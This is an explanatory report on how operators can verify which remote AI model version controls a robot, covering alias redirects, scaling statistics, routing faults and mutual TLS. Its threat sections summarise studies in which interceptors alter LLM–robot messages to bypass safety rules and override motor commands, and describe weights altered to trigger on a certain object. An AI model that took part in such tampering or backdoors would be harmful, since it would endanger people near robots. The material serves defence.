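# Verifying which AI model version a robot is receiving outputs from

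## How a robot uses a remote model, and what counts as its version

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are neural networks that control robots. A VLA takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and outputs motor actions. Many VLAs need a larger graphics processor (GPU) than a robot carries, so operators often run them on a separate machine called the policy server, which may be in the same building or in a distant data centre. The robot sends its images to the server and carries out the actions the server returns.

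Engineers test a particular version of a model on a particular robot before deploying it. When the model runs on a remote machine, the robot acts on whatever that machine returns. A reply from another model, or from the tested model with different settings, usually looks the same, a grid of numbers of the expected size. Verifying the model version means establishing, before the robot acts on a reply, that the reply came from the version the engineers approved. How far this is possible depends first on what the two machines send each other.

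### From camera to motor

The robotics company Physical Intelligence publishes its models with open-source software called openpi, whose documentation includes example code for the exchange between a robot and a remote server. A client program on the robot takes one image from a fixed camera and one from a wrist camera, shrinks each to 224 by 224 pixels, and sends them to the server with the robot's state and the instruction. The server rescales the state to the range used in training, runs the model, and returns an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before it needs the next response.

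*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes most current VLAs as working in two stages inside the server. A vision-language model first turns the images and the instruction into internal values. A second network then starts from random numbers and refines them, typically in 5 to 10 steps, into a chunk of 10 to 50 actions. Because the starting numbers are random, the same version can return slightly different chunks for the same request.

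In openpi's example, the client specifies a host and a port but no model name, and the server runs whichever policy somebody loaded when starting it. To choose that policy, Isaac Lab Arena, a framework for evaluating robot policies in simulation, passes openpi's server a configuration (architecture and data transforms) and a directory (weights and scaling statistics). The model-serving program SGLang accepts a name with the request but uses the currently loaded policy if the client omits it. In the version of the openpi protocol that the vLLM project implements, the server sends its configuration once, when the robot connects, and answers every later observation with a bare array that contains no reference to that first message.

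Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, distinguish robots that stand idle while the model computes from robots that request the next chunk of actions while still executing the current one. Overlapping removes the pauses, but the arm then acts on older images. In their simulated trials, heavier overlap lowered task success by up to 56 percentage points. Holding a chunk back to check it also makes its images older, which limits the time available for checking.

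### Plans, poses and motor actions

Some remote models return simple commands instead of motor actions. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen et al., 2026) emulates the control loop of a humanoid robot whose remote model takes a camera frame and returns FORWARD, LEFT, RIGHT or STOP. In such a setup, a local controller works out how to move the legs. A person can read the commands in the log, and simple local software can block FORWARD when a wall is in the way. Such checks are much harder when the model returns a chunk of several hundred decimal numbers.

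Other designs fall in between. In *Running the policy server*, from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI-ML), the robot interface takes 20 numbers giving the position, orientation and grip of two hands, and local software converts them into joint commands. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the cloud returns only "planning features", internal values that a small network on the robot combines with a fresh camera image to produce actions. The version then includes both the cloud model and the network on the robot. If the cloud model came from a different release, the robot's network would receive values unlike those it was trained on.

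### Why operators move the model off the robot

The usual reason for running the model remotely is speed, and measurements support this with some qualifications. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) used the Physical Intelligence model π0.5 to control a pair of small robot arms, which had to hand over a roll of tape and put it in a box. They ran the task twenty times on each of two computers. The arms succeeded in 80% of attempts with a data-centre GPU (an Nvidia A100), but in only 30% with a Jetson Orin AGX, a common robot computer. With the Jetson, they ran out of queued actions before the next chunk arrived, so they moved in jerks.

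| Study | Model | On the robot | Nearby server | Cloud | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pohland and colleagues | π0.5, chunks of 50 actions | 144 ms (Jetson Thor), 440 ms (Orin AGX) | slower than the cloud GPU | 60 ms | generating one chunk |
| Jung and colleagues | four VLAs | 304–2,603 ms (AGX Orin) | 117–396 ms | not measured | inference only |
| Yet and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, one command | 4.7–5.4 s (Orin NX) | 0.39–0.61 s | 0.51–0.64 s | whole request, network included |

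The larger Jetson Thor also reached 80%, so for that task the cloud did not improve success over a strong onboard computer. However, Pohland and colleagues estimate that offloading would save enough battery power to give a mobile robot several more hours of operation. Adamopoulos and colleagues found a bigger speed difference, with a factory server over WiFi 7 up to about three times faster than a Thor on the robot.

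Network delay offsets some of this gain. When Pohland and colleagues added a delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way to a nearby server, success fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of two attempts if they again made twenty. The cloud company Modal (2026) reports a network overhead of only 10 to 15 milliseconds for Physical Intelligence's robots, though it is describing its own product. Onboard computers are also improving, and *VLA-HWBench* (2026) describes inference on the robot as increasingly feasible.

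LiveKit's *Remote inference*, which is vendor documentation, lists sharing compute across a fleet and updating policies "without reflashing hardware" as advantages besides speed. Remote updates cause much of the verification problem, because whoever can update the policy without touching the robot can also do so without telling its operator.

### An arm that asks once a second

The example used from here on is an arm with six joints and a gripper. It requests chunks of 50 actions from a policy server and executes them at 50 Hz, so each chunk lasts one second. Both figures are realistic. openpi's *Normalization statistics* gives 50 Hz as the control rate of two common makes of arm, and Pohland and colleagues used chunks of 50, although their arms executed only 20 actions from each. The example arm executes all 50 and requests the next chunk while the current one runs. Each action has seven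 numbers, so a response has 350, and one wrong response steers the arm for a full second unless a local safety limit intervenes.

### Why weights alone are not a version

It is tempting to identify a model with its weights, the learned numbers that engineers store in a file known as a checkpoint. For robots this leaves out too much. Joints differ in range and units, so developers train VLAs on rescaled actions, and the software has to undo the rescaling before the motors can use the output. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists several common methods. In one of them, z-score scaling, the software computes for each joint:

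action = mean + standard deviation × model output

The mean and standard deviation come from training data for a particular robot. If they are 0.10 and 0.20 radians for the example arm's shoulder (invented figures), and the model's output for this joint rises from 0 to 1.5 over one chunk, the shoulder turns from 0.10 to 0.40 radians, about 17 degrees in one second. If the server loads the same weights with another robot's statistics, a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.60, the same outputs move the shoulder from 0.40 to 1.30 radians. The arm first jumps 17 degrees to 0.40 radians, then turns 52 degrees in one second, three times as fast as intended.

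Such a mix-up is easy to make because openpi supplies statistics for nine robot set-ups, and a short identifier in a configuration file selects among them. Even the physical quantity can differ, since most of the set-ups use joint angles while the one named DROID uses joint velocities.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, tested the effect on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Tai rescaled recorded demonstrations, decoded them with the statistics of a closely related dataset and replayed them from the same starting positions. The scaling used the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the mean and standard deviation, but the principle is the same. Of 28 demonstrations that succeeded with the right statistics, 2 succeeded with the wrong ones. On a second group of tasks, the number of successes fell from 26 out of 26 to none. Moving the statistics a quarter of the way towards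 the wrong values reduced the 28 successes to 17.

These were replays in a simulator, and Tai claims nothing about physical robots. A live VLA gets new images after each chunk and might correct part of the error. But the experiment isolates the cause, and comparing checkpoint files would have shown no difference between the successful runs and the failures.

Tai argues that any field that changes the action reaching the controller is part of the policy's identity, so this problem bears on which model is running even if it looks like an ordinary configuration bug. That seems right for verification, because an operator who approved a movement has no reason to care which file altered it. *FAN* (2026) makes the same point about training, where developers who recompute the statistics while adapting a model to new tasks change the physical meaning of its predictions.

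A model version is the weights together with everything else that shapes the output: image preprocessing, action scaling, the system prompt (fixed text that accompanies every request), sampling settings, numerical precision and the serving code. Providers may lower numerical precision to speed up responses. When Yet and colleagues ran one model on a nearby server, 74% of requests finished within half a second at 16-bit precision, compared with 98% with compressed weights. Their test system chose among such variants according to the deadline. They measured latency but not the quality of the commands, so the effect on a robot's choices remains an open question.

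*FluxVLA Engine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) packages weights, configuration and scaling statistics as one unit, so that an engineer can rebuild the policy without searching for missing files. This package is close to the inventory a version check needs, but it excludes the surrounding software and the hardware.

### Five causes of a wrong source

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on robots by the first boundary the attacker crosses, and treats the network and the model's supply chain as separate entry points. The same approach helps here if we also include causes that aren't attacks. Five different events can cause the example arm to receive the wrong numbers, and they leave different traces.

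An attacker on the network, such as someone who controls the building's wireless router, can replace a chunk on its way to the arm. This is easy on an unencrypted connection, and the address in the Toyota Research Institute's instructions begins with "ws://", the unencrypted form. The robot still receives a well-formed array. The provider's log contains the chunk the server sent, or no request at all if the attacker replied without forwarding the request. Only comparing the provider's log with a record of what the robot received would expose the change.

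Encryption does not protect against a dishonest relay, an intermediary that decrypts requests and responses and forwards them between client and provider. A relay can charge for a large model but send the request to a cheaper one. The robot's connection to the relay is still valid, and the cheaper model's provider sees an ordinary customer, so only the relay's operator can see both which model was paid for and which one received the request.

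The provider may also change the version on purpose, to fix a fault or save money. It often does this behind an alias, a model name that it can point at a new version. The provider's staff know about the change and record it, but the operator still sees the same name and address. The change can be quick, since Modal says Physical Intelligence's checkpoints load in under 30 seconds on its machines.

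A routing or deployment error can accidentally send a robot's request to the wrong model. The server that Adamopoulos and colleagues built can host eight models on four GPUs for up to 64 robots, and the models may be fine-tuned variants of a single architecture. Such variants can return arrays of the same shape, so a misdirected request may not cause an error message. The provider's logs may well contain evidence of the error, but the operator cannot see them and the provider has no particular reason to check.

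Altered weights are probably the hardest case. An intruder or a dishonest employee overwrites the checkpoint on the server without changing its name, or the file was tampered with before it arrived. The address, model name and server credentials remain genuine. An alteration that takes effect only when a certain object appears would also pass casual testing. The provider can find it by comparing the file with a trusted record, but the robot gets no sign of it until the arm moves wrongly.

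### Digests, signatures, certificates and nonces

Most technical defences combine four tools. One is a digest, a short string that a public formula computes from a file or message of any length. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 32-byte digest. Changing one number in the arm's chunk from 0.40 to 0.41 produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different chunk with the same digest. Engineers can therefore compare two copies of a checkpoint by comparing their 32-byte digests. A digest covers only the data it was computed from, so Tai wants the scaling statistics hashed along with the rest of the policy.

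A digital signature identifies who signed a message, which a digest cannot do because anyone can compute one. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a message, the signer computes a signature from the private key and the message's digest, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the server signs each chunk, the check fails when a router or relay alters a number. The signature proves that the holder of the private key released those 350 numbers, but not which weights produced them, because a server running the wrong version can also produce valid signatures. Tying a key to the loaded software requires special hardware called a trusted execution environment.

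The robot also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a given name, such as the address of the policy server. A certificate authority, which can be an organisation or the operator's own security team, signs the certificate. The robot's software already contains the authority's public key.

An attacker could still record a signed chunk on Monday, when the table is empty, and deliver it on Tuesday, when somebody's hand is there. The signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the robot puts a nonce, a fresh random value, in every request, and the server includes it in what it signs. The robot would then reject Monday's chunk on Tuesday because it contains an old nonce.

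## Version names, pinning and silent updates

An operator can start by requesting the right version by name. Each request to a commercial model service contains a model identifier, which is the name of the model the client wants. The provider's software looks up this name in a table and forwards the request to a machine running the matching model. The provider's staff can edit the table at any time. If they change the entry for a name, every customer who uses it gets a different model from the next request onwards, without having changed anything themselves.

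Pinning means accepting outputs from only one stated version. An operator who pins by name relies on the provider to keep that name assigned to the same weights, because the provider can change the weights without changing the name. A digest computed from the weights would change with them, but the robot can check it remotely only if the server has a trusted execution environment.

### What a name promises

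Google publishes naming rules for the models that developers call through its Gemini API, including a family made for robots. Google distinguishes four kinds of name.

| Kind of name | Example | What Google promises |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | gemini-3.6-flash | the model usually does not change |
| Preview | gemini-robotics-er-2-preview | at least two weeks' notice of deprecation |
| Latest | gemini-flash-latest | moves with every new release; two weeks' notice by email of breaking changes |
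| Experimental | none given | availability may change; usually unsuitable for production |

Google advises most production applications to use a specific stable model. Some model names include a date, such as gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025. Developers call these versions dated snapshots, and the date at least makes clear that a later release should have a different name.

A "latest" name is an alias that the provider can switch to a different model. According to its release notes, Google switched gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Under Google's rule, the alias should have moved again with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 in September, although the notes for those releases don't mention it. A developer relying on the alias could have used five different models in under eight months without changing any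 code.

The promised email does not cover all of these moves. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation, Google amended the rule on 20 July 2026 to specify that the two weeks' notice applies to breaking changes. Google's page does not define the term, but developers normally use it for changes that stop a client program from working. For example, in September Google renamed a command in its Antigravity agent from write_file to write_to_file.

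A model change can affect a robot without breaking its program. Suppose the example arm asks a remote model for the point in the camera image where it should grasp a mug. The old version always returned a point on the middle of the mug, so the engineers set the gripper's width and force for that. A new version returns a point on the handle, which is arguably better. The format is the same, so the program still runs, but the gripper closes on the handle with settings meant for the middle.

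A customer cannot always tell from a name whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses through a separate service, published a table of its automatically updated aliases in spring 2026. The alias gemini-2.0-flash pointed to gemini-2.0-flash-001, so a customer could pin that version by using the longer name. For the next generation, the alias and the version were both named gemini-2.5-flash. A customer who used that name may have believed it was pinned, but Google Cloud's rule for aliases allowed it to move to the next stable model.

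### Spot's inspection service

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, walks inspection rounds in factories and power plants and photographs equipment. A service called AIVI-Learning interprets the pictures, for instance by reading a gauge or estimating the liquid level in a tank or pipe from its sight glass. AIVI-Learning is part of Orbit, the company's fleet-management software. A factory can run Orbit on its own premises, but the AIVI-Learning models run on Boston Dynamics' servers.

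On 8 April 2026 Boston Dynamics finished moving all AIVI-Learning customers to a model based on Google's Gemini. The company names Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, as part of the new service. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and Google Deepmind are using Gemini to make Spot smarter* (2026) dates the public announcement to 14 April, the day Google released ER 1.6. By then the new service had been interpreting customers' photographs for six days, though Boston Dynamics may well have told its customers privately.

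AIVI-Learning is optional, but customers who use it must share data with Boston Dynamics, which uses the data to train and improve the models. The announcement mentions no way to select a version, stay on an old one or get notice of the next change. Boston Dynamics advertises "Zero-Downtime Upgrades", in which it keeps refining the cloud models and customers don't have to install anything. In January, before Gemini arrived, The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026) already described cloud models that the company could update regularly without a new release of Orbit.

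Boston Dynamics says the change made inspections more accurate. Even if that is true for every customer, the change can cause trouble for one who had adapted to the old model's errors. For example, staff might have noticed that the old model read a sight glass 5 points too low, and set the low-level alarm at 35% so that it would sound when the tank was really at 40%. With a new model that reads the glass correctly, the alarm would not sound until the tank fell to 35%. The plot of past readings would also jump by 5 points on 8 April, which an engineer could mistake for a change in the tank.

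AIVI-Learning now displays the model's reasoning with each result. This may help staff notice a strange reading, but a written explanation does not identify the model that wrote it.

In this service, a different model changes what the operator reads but does not directly change how Spot walks. Boston Dynamics has also let a Google model, the older Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, choose Spot's actions in a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon. The company gave the model a short list of tools for moving between locations, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. Spot's own software did the walking and worked out the arm movements. A substitute model could therefore make Spot pick up the wrong object, but it could not change how the software controls the arm.

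The engineers also found that small changes in how they worded their instructions produced noticeably better results. For example, they had to explain that the front cameras sit too low to show the top of a table. They tuned these instructions by trial and error on ER 1.5, which Google shut down on 30 April 2026. Only new trials can show whether the same wording works equally well with its successors.

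### Gemini Robotics ER

The "ER" models are vision-language models that answer in text. They locate objects, plan tasks and call other software, such as a VLA, to carry out movements. Developers can use them directly through the Gemini API, so here the customer does choose a model name.

Google opened ER 2 to developers on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) stress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots must time their decisions to the speed of the physical world. The release includes a second endpoint for continuous audio and video. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the standard ER 2 model builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and users of ER 1.6 migrate by changing the model name in their requests.

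Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists one version for each of the two ER 2 endpoints and one for ER 1.6. All three are previews, so a developer cannot pin a stable version or a dated snapshot. Requesting gemini-robotics-er-2-preview rules out ER 1.6, provided Google honours the name. Google says that models with stable names usually don't change, but it doesn't say this about previews. The page gives the month of each model's latest update, which a developer could monitor.

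On the day it released ER 2, Google announced that it would shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August. That gave developers 32 days to move to the new model, twice the 16 days they had when ER 1.6 replaced ER 1.5. A team that builds a robot application and tests it on hardware may need more than 32 days.

It is less clear whether Google shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August. Google's *Gemini deprecations* explains that a listed shutdown date is the earliest possible one, and in mid-October Google still listed ER 1.6 among its models, without the "Shut down" label it put on several others. A request for ER 1.6 in September could have reached ER 1.6, failed, or reached another model under the old name. Spot's owners, who use the model through Boston Dynamics' AIVI-Learning, face the same uncertainty. If Google did retire ER 1.6, Boston Dynamics had to switch AIVI-Learning to another model, unless it has a separate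 arrangement with Google. Its April announcement describes no way for customers to check whether the model has changed.

### When another model answers

Google defines shutdown as turning a model off completely, so that its endpoint is no longer available. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 ("not found") error, so the client can at least detect that something has changed.

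Often, though, Google keeps the old name working and sends its requests to a newer model. On 9 March 2026 it shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro and pointed the name at Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 8 October it did the same to two stable models, so requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash and requests for gemini-3.5-flash go to gemini-3.6-flash. Google published these redirects in its release notes, but a robot does not read the notes, and they contain no warning of the October redirects before the day they took effect.

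The redirects also depend on which of Google's services the customer uses. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed gemini-3.7-flash and gemini-3.5-flash as supported models on 16 November, more than five weeks after the developer service began redirecting both names. Two robots that request gemini-3.7-flash at the same time can therefore receive outputs from different models if one uses the developer service and the other uses Google Cloud.

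A redirect may send requests to a quite different model. *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a page on Releasebot, which republishes companies' release notes, includes a notice of 2 November that requests for gemini-2.5-pro will go to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December. This will replace a model from Google's larger Pro line with one from its faster Flash line. According to the notice, there will also be breaking changes to the request format, so some programs will fail visibly while simpler ones will keep running on the new model.

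Other redirects are nearly harmless. When Google redirected a preview of its embedding model, which turns text and images into lists of numbers for searching, it said the numbers remained compatible with those already stored, according to Releasebot. This assurance is useful because it concerns the model's output. No equivalent exists for a robot's planner, where "compatible" would have to mean that the robot still does the task.

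Providers also redirect individual requests for safety reasons. OpenAI (2025) announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The policy concerned chat users in distress, and there is no published case of this happening to a robot. But such a filter examines the content of each request, so if a robotics service had one, a kitchen robot might get its usual model for requests about spoons and a different one for requests about knives. A test that used only spoons would miss the change.

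Unlike redirects and safety fallbacks, some substitutions are accidental. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such case among the faults that degraded Claude models that summer. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

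The customers had asked for the right model, and Anthropic intended to provide it. Its routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, that user's later requests probably went there too. If the example arm's provider had such a fault, one arm might get many chunks in a row from the wrong server while its neighbour got none. An engineer testing the service from a laptop could easily miss the problem.

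### The version field in a response

Many services return the model's name along with its answer. Responses from the Gemini API, for example, can include a `modelVersion` field. The robot can compare this field with the name its engineers approved and not act if they differ. The comparison takes well under a millisecond, and the provider only has to supply the field.

How much the check detects depends on where the value comes from. If the machine that runs the model fills in the field from its own configuration, the check will detect a moved alias, a redirect and some routing errors. If the service's front-end software copies the name from the request, the field will always match and the check will detect none of these. A developer can test for this by requesting an alias such as gemini-flash-latest. If the field contains the same alias, it is probably a copy, while a specific version name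 indicates that the service resolved the alias before answering.

Even a truthful field describes only part of the version. In Anthropic's routing error, the difference was in the servers' configuration, so a field containing only the name "Claude Sonnet 4" would have matched throughout. The example arm would also receive a matching name if the server used the wrong scaling statistics or overwritten weights.

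The field is also an unsigned statement by the provider, and anyone who handles the response can change the field. A dishonest relay can insert the name of the model the customer paid for. The field therefore helps detect changes that nobody is trying to hide. Most updates and redirects are of this kind, so the field is worth checking and storing with every response, although a match does not prove which model produced the output.

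Some robots receive no version field, including those that get only bare arrays from vLLM. With AIVI-Learning, Google would send any version field to Boston Dynamics, which made the request. The factory would see it only if Boston Dynamics passed it on.

### The argument over pinning

The main argument for pinning is that tests apply only to the version that was tested. Even if a provider truthfully reports that a new model is better on average, it can make a particular robot worse at its task. The engineers of the Spot demonstration got noticeably different results by rewording a sentence, and Tai's simulated replays often failed after a modest error in the scaling statistics. Neither result measures the effect of a provider's update, but both make it hard to assume that a small upstream change will have only a small effect on the robot's actions.

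Pinning also matters after an accident. Investigators will want to send the recorded camera images to the same model and see what it does. They may not get the same action chunk, but they can repeat the request a hundred times and see how often the arm would have swung towards the person. If they use an alias that has since moved to another version, they will be testing a different model.

One good reason to allow automatic updates is that providers can fix a model's faults quickly. If AIVI-Learning overlooks puddles on a dark floor, Boston Dynamics can correct this for every factory at once. A factory that had pinned the old version would keep the fault until someone approved the new one, which might take months in a small company. The provider also sees faults across many sites, so it may know about a problem long before a given customer does. If an operator has no test rig and no robotics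 engineers, the provider's testing may be the only testing the new version gets, whether or not the operator pins versions.

The weight of these arguments depends on what the model controls. When a person reads the output before anything happens, as with many inspection reports, an unexpected improvement does limited harm and a quick fix is valuable. Printing the version next to each reading would still help staff explain a jump in the plot. When the output moves a robot's arm, the first sign of a bad update may be a collision, so the argument for pinning seems clearly stronger. Pinning lets the operator decide when to update, but the operator then has to test and approve each new version.

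Google likewise recommends specific stable models for production, and Google Cloud tells customers who have to change models quickly to test all mission-critical features first. But a customer who follows this advice may have to change models and test again quite soon.

### How retirement ends a pin

Keeping an old model running requires expensive hardware, and few providers will do it indefinitely. The dates below come from Google's developer service. "Notice" is the time from the first announcement in the release notes to the model's actual or scheduled end date.

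| Name | Released | Ended or due to end | Notice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-robotics-er-1.5-preview | 25 Sept 2025 | 30 Apr 2026 | 16 days | shut down |
| gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview | 14 Apr 2026 | 31 Aug 2026 (as announced) | 32 days | unclear |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 days | redirected to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| gemini-3.7-flash (stable) | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | none | redirected to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
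| gemini-2.5-pro (stable) | 17 June 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 (as announced) | 29 days | redirect to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was labelled "stable" but lasted eight weeks under its own name, less than either of the robotics previews. Google gave 11 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro, less than the two weeks it now promises for previews, though it may have made that promise after the shutdown.

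Published shutdown dates are also unreliable for planning. In June 2026 Google gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tech Dev Notes records that Google removed the date on 3 August, and on 18 September Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Google gave that notice 45 days later. An operator who had relied on the September statement would have had four weeks in November to choose a new model, test it and rewrite the affected requests.

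A pinned model can also lose settings while its name stays valid. On 21 July Google deprecated three sampling parameters, including temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. An operator who tested a robot at a low temperature to make its plans more repeatable can no longer count on being able to set it.

When a provider retires a pinned model, an error is better for most robots than a redirect to another model. The example arm would finish its current chunk, find no new one and stop within a second, provided its engineers had planned for an empty queue. Production would halt, but the arm would not act on an untested model. Redirects suit chat services and office software, where a slightly different answer is usually better than none. Providers could let each customer choose between an error and a redirect. Until they do, a robot's operator needs to both read the release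 notes and compare the version field, because neither is reliable by itself.

The most durable way to pin a version is to keep a copy of the weights. An operator who runs an openpi policy server with a downloaded checkpoint controls which version each name refers to and can keep the same version for as long as the hardware lasts. However, that operator gives up the provider's fixes and has to pay for the GPU. Google offers its ER models to developers through its API, where each version is available only until Google retires it.

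## How the robot and the server authenticate each other

Anyone who can change messages between the robot and the server can change both the actions and the version field. To prevent this, the two machines have to authenticate each other and protect their messages from tampering.

### Changing a robot's commands on the way

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, tried this kind of attack on a robot vacuum cleaner. They started with a simulation, then used a tabletop version, and finally fitted a commercial vacuum with a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The Pi ran an object detector and exchanged messages with ChatGPT models. The attacker could read and change these messages and insert new ones.

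Shaikh and colleagues evaluated four attacks across three models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo). Two changed what the robot sent to the model, and two changed what came back. They report that a remote attacker could get around safety rules, override motor commands and give the user false feedback.

Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, consider altered replies the more dangerous kind of attack. In their example, the model orders the vacuum to stop cleaning, and the attacker replaces this with an order to continue. The model's safety training can't help, because the model's answer never reaches the motors. The three models are now old, but a newer one would do no better against this attack.

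The attacker in the study can already alter the messages. The study shows what interception can lead to on a physical robot, but not how hard it is to gain that access.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) identifies where such an attacker could intervene. In the system it describes, a robot connects wirelessly to a nearby edge server, which requests a plan from a language model in the cloud and turns the plan into commands. Between the cloud and the edge server, an attacker can swap the plan, or tamper with address lookup or certificates so that the edge server contacts a rogue model. Between the edge server and the robot, an attacker can alter a command, replay an old one, or set up a fake access point that impersonates the edge server.

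The vacuum had only one link to protect, because its onboard Pi called the model directly. When a robot reaches the cloud through an edge server, operators have to protect both links. Even if the robot's connection to the edge server is perfectly secure, it will still carry out a plan that somebody altered between the edge server and the cloud. Nagaraja and colleagues worked from diagrams and published attacks, and they leave tests on a physical robot to later work.

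### The handshake

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". Normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS the client, here the robot, has to do so as well. The two machines go through a handshake before they exchange any images or actions. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the main steps are these:

1. The robot sends a fresh random value and a number that it has computed from a new secret.
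2. The server replies with its own random value and a number computed from its own new secret. Each side combines its secret with the number it received, and both arrive at the same shared value. They derive encryption keys from this value and encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server asks for the robot's certificate and sends its own. The robot checks that an authority it trusts signed the server's certificate, that the certificate is still valid, and that the name in it matches the address the robot meant to reach.
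4. Certificates are public, so an impostor could send a copy. The server therefore uses its private key to sign a digest of all the messages so far, and the robot checks this signature with the public key in the certificate.
5. The robot sends its certificate and signs the conversation in the same way. The server makes similar checks, and can also look the robot up in a list of machines it serves.

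An example with small numbers shows how step 2 works. Both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The robot picks the secret 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The server picks the secret 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The robot then computes the remainder of 17³, the server computes the remainder of 10⁷, and both get 14. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 17. The eavesdropper could try every possible secret with numbers this small, so real systems use enormous numbers, and usually a different kind of arithmetic.

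An interceptor could still carry out step 2 separately with each side, sharing one set of keys with the robot and another with the server. In step 4, however, the server signs the messages it exchanged with the interceptor, and the robot checks that signature against the messages it sent and received. The messages differ, so the check fails. Without the server's private key, the interceptor cannot forge a signature that would pass.

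After the handshake, both sides encrypt their messages with the session keys they derived from the shared value. Each message includes a short code that depends on these keys, the content and the message's place in the sequence. If a router alters a message or replays an earlier one, the code no longer matches and the connection fails.

This protection adds little time or data. The handshake adds one network round trip to each new connection, or 20 milliseconds if messages take 10 milliseconds each way, and an arm can keep its connection open for hours. A chunk of 350 numbers is 1,400 bytes at four bytes per number, and TLS 1.3 typically adds 22 bytes. The time needed for encryption would hardly affect the arm.

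An attacker on the network can still delay messages. A chunk that arrives half a second late passes every TLS check, so the arm needs its own limit on how old the images used to compute each chunk may be.

Commercial model services usually identify their customers by an API key, a secret string that the client sends with each request over ordinary TLS. TLS also lets the client verify the server's identity. But the API key must be in the client's memory, where, as Nagaraja and colleagues point out, an intruder on the edge server can find it. The intruder can then use it from any computer. With mutual TLS, the robot proves its identity using a private key that never has to leave the robot.

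### Keys for a fleet of robots

The robot's private key is best kept in a hardware key store, such as a security chip on the main board or a protected area of the processor. The hardware generates the key pair itself and signs digests on request, but offers no way to read out the private key. An intruder who takes over the robot's operating system can request signatures during the intrusion, but can't copy the key and impersonate the robot later.

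Keeping the key in an ordinary file also means that an engineer who sets up one arm and copies its disk to 39 others gives all forty the same key. If a thief takes one arm, the operator can't block it without blocking the other 39.

To issue a certificate, the operator's certificate authority needs the robot's public key and evidence that the key belongs to that robot. A technician standing next to the robot can confirm this. Some manufacturers instead install a certificate at the factory, which the robot uses to apply for one from the operator. This suits large fleets, but the operator has to trust the manufacturer's records.

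Each robot must renew its certificate before it expires. If certificates last 30 days and robots renew them after 20, the operator has 10 days to repair a broken certificate authority before arms start to lose their connections. A spare arm stored for two months will have an expired certificate when somebody needs it. A wrong clock can also prevent a connection. If a robot starts up with its clock set to 1970, every certificate appears not yet valid and the robot refuses to connect.

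Blocking a stolen robot is fairly easy, because the operator can remove it from the list on the server. A stolen server key is harder, because the operator has to get every robot to reject the old certificate. Robots can download lists of revoked certificates, but the operator must decide what they do when the download fails. If they keep running, an attacker who blocks the download can keep using the stolen key. If they stop, a fault in the list server halts production. Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage in both cases.

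The two sides check certificates during the handshake, so revoking a certificate does not by itself end an open connection, and some robots stay connected for days. Operators who want revocation to take effect within an hour must close and reopen connections at least hourly, or cut off the affected machine by other means.

### Pinning the server's certificate

A computer's operating system normally trusts many public certificate authorities, and any of them could, by mistake or under pressure, issue a certificate for the policy server's name to someone else. Certificate pinning reduces this risk. The robot stores a digest of the server's public key, or of one authority's key, and rejects connections that don't match, even if the certificate is otherwise valid.

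Pinning the provider's key can lock robots out of the server. If the provider replaces the key without warning, the pin no longer matches and every robot in the fleet loses its connection at the same moment. If updates arrive over that same connection, the operator may have to visit each robot to fix it. A spare pin helps if the provider has already generated the next key and published its digest. Customers of large commercial services often have no say in when the provider changes its keys, so pinning is hard to recommend there.

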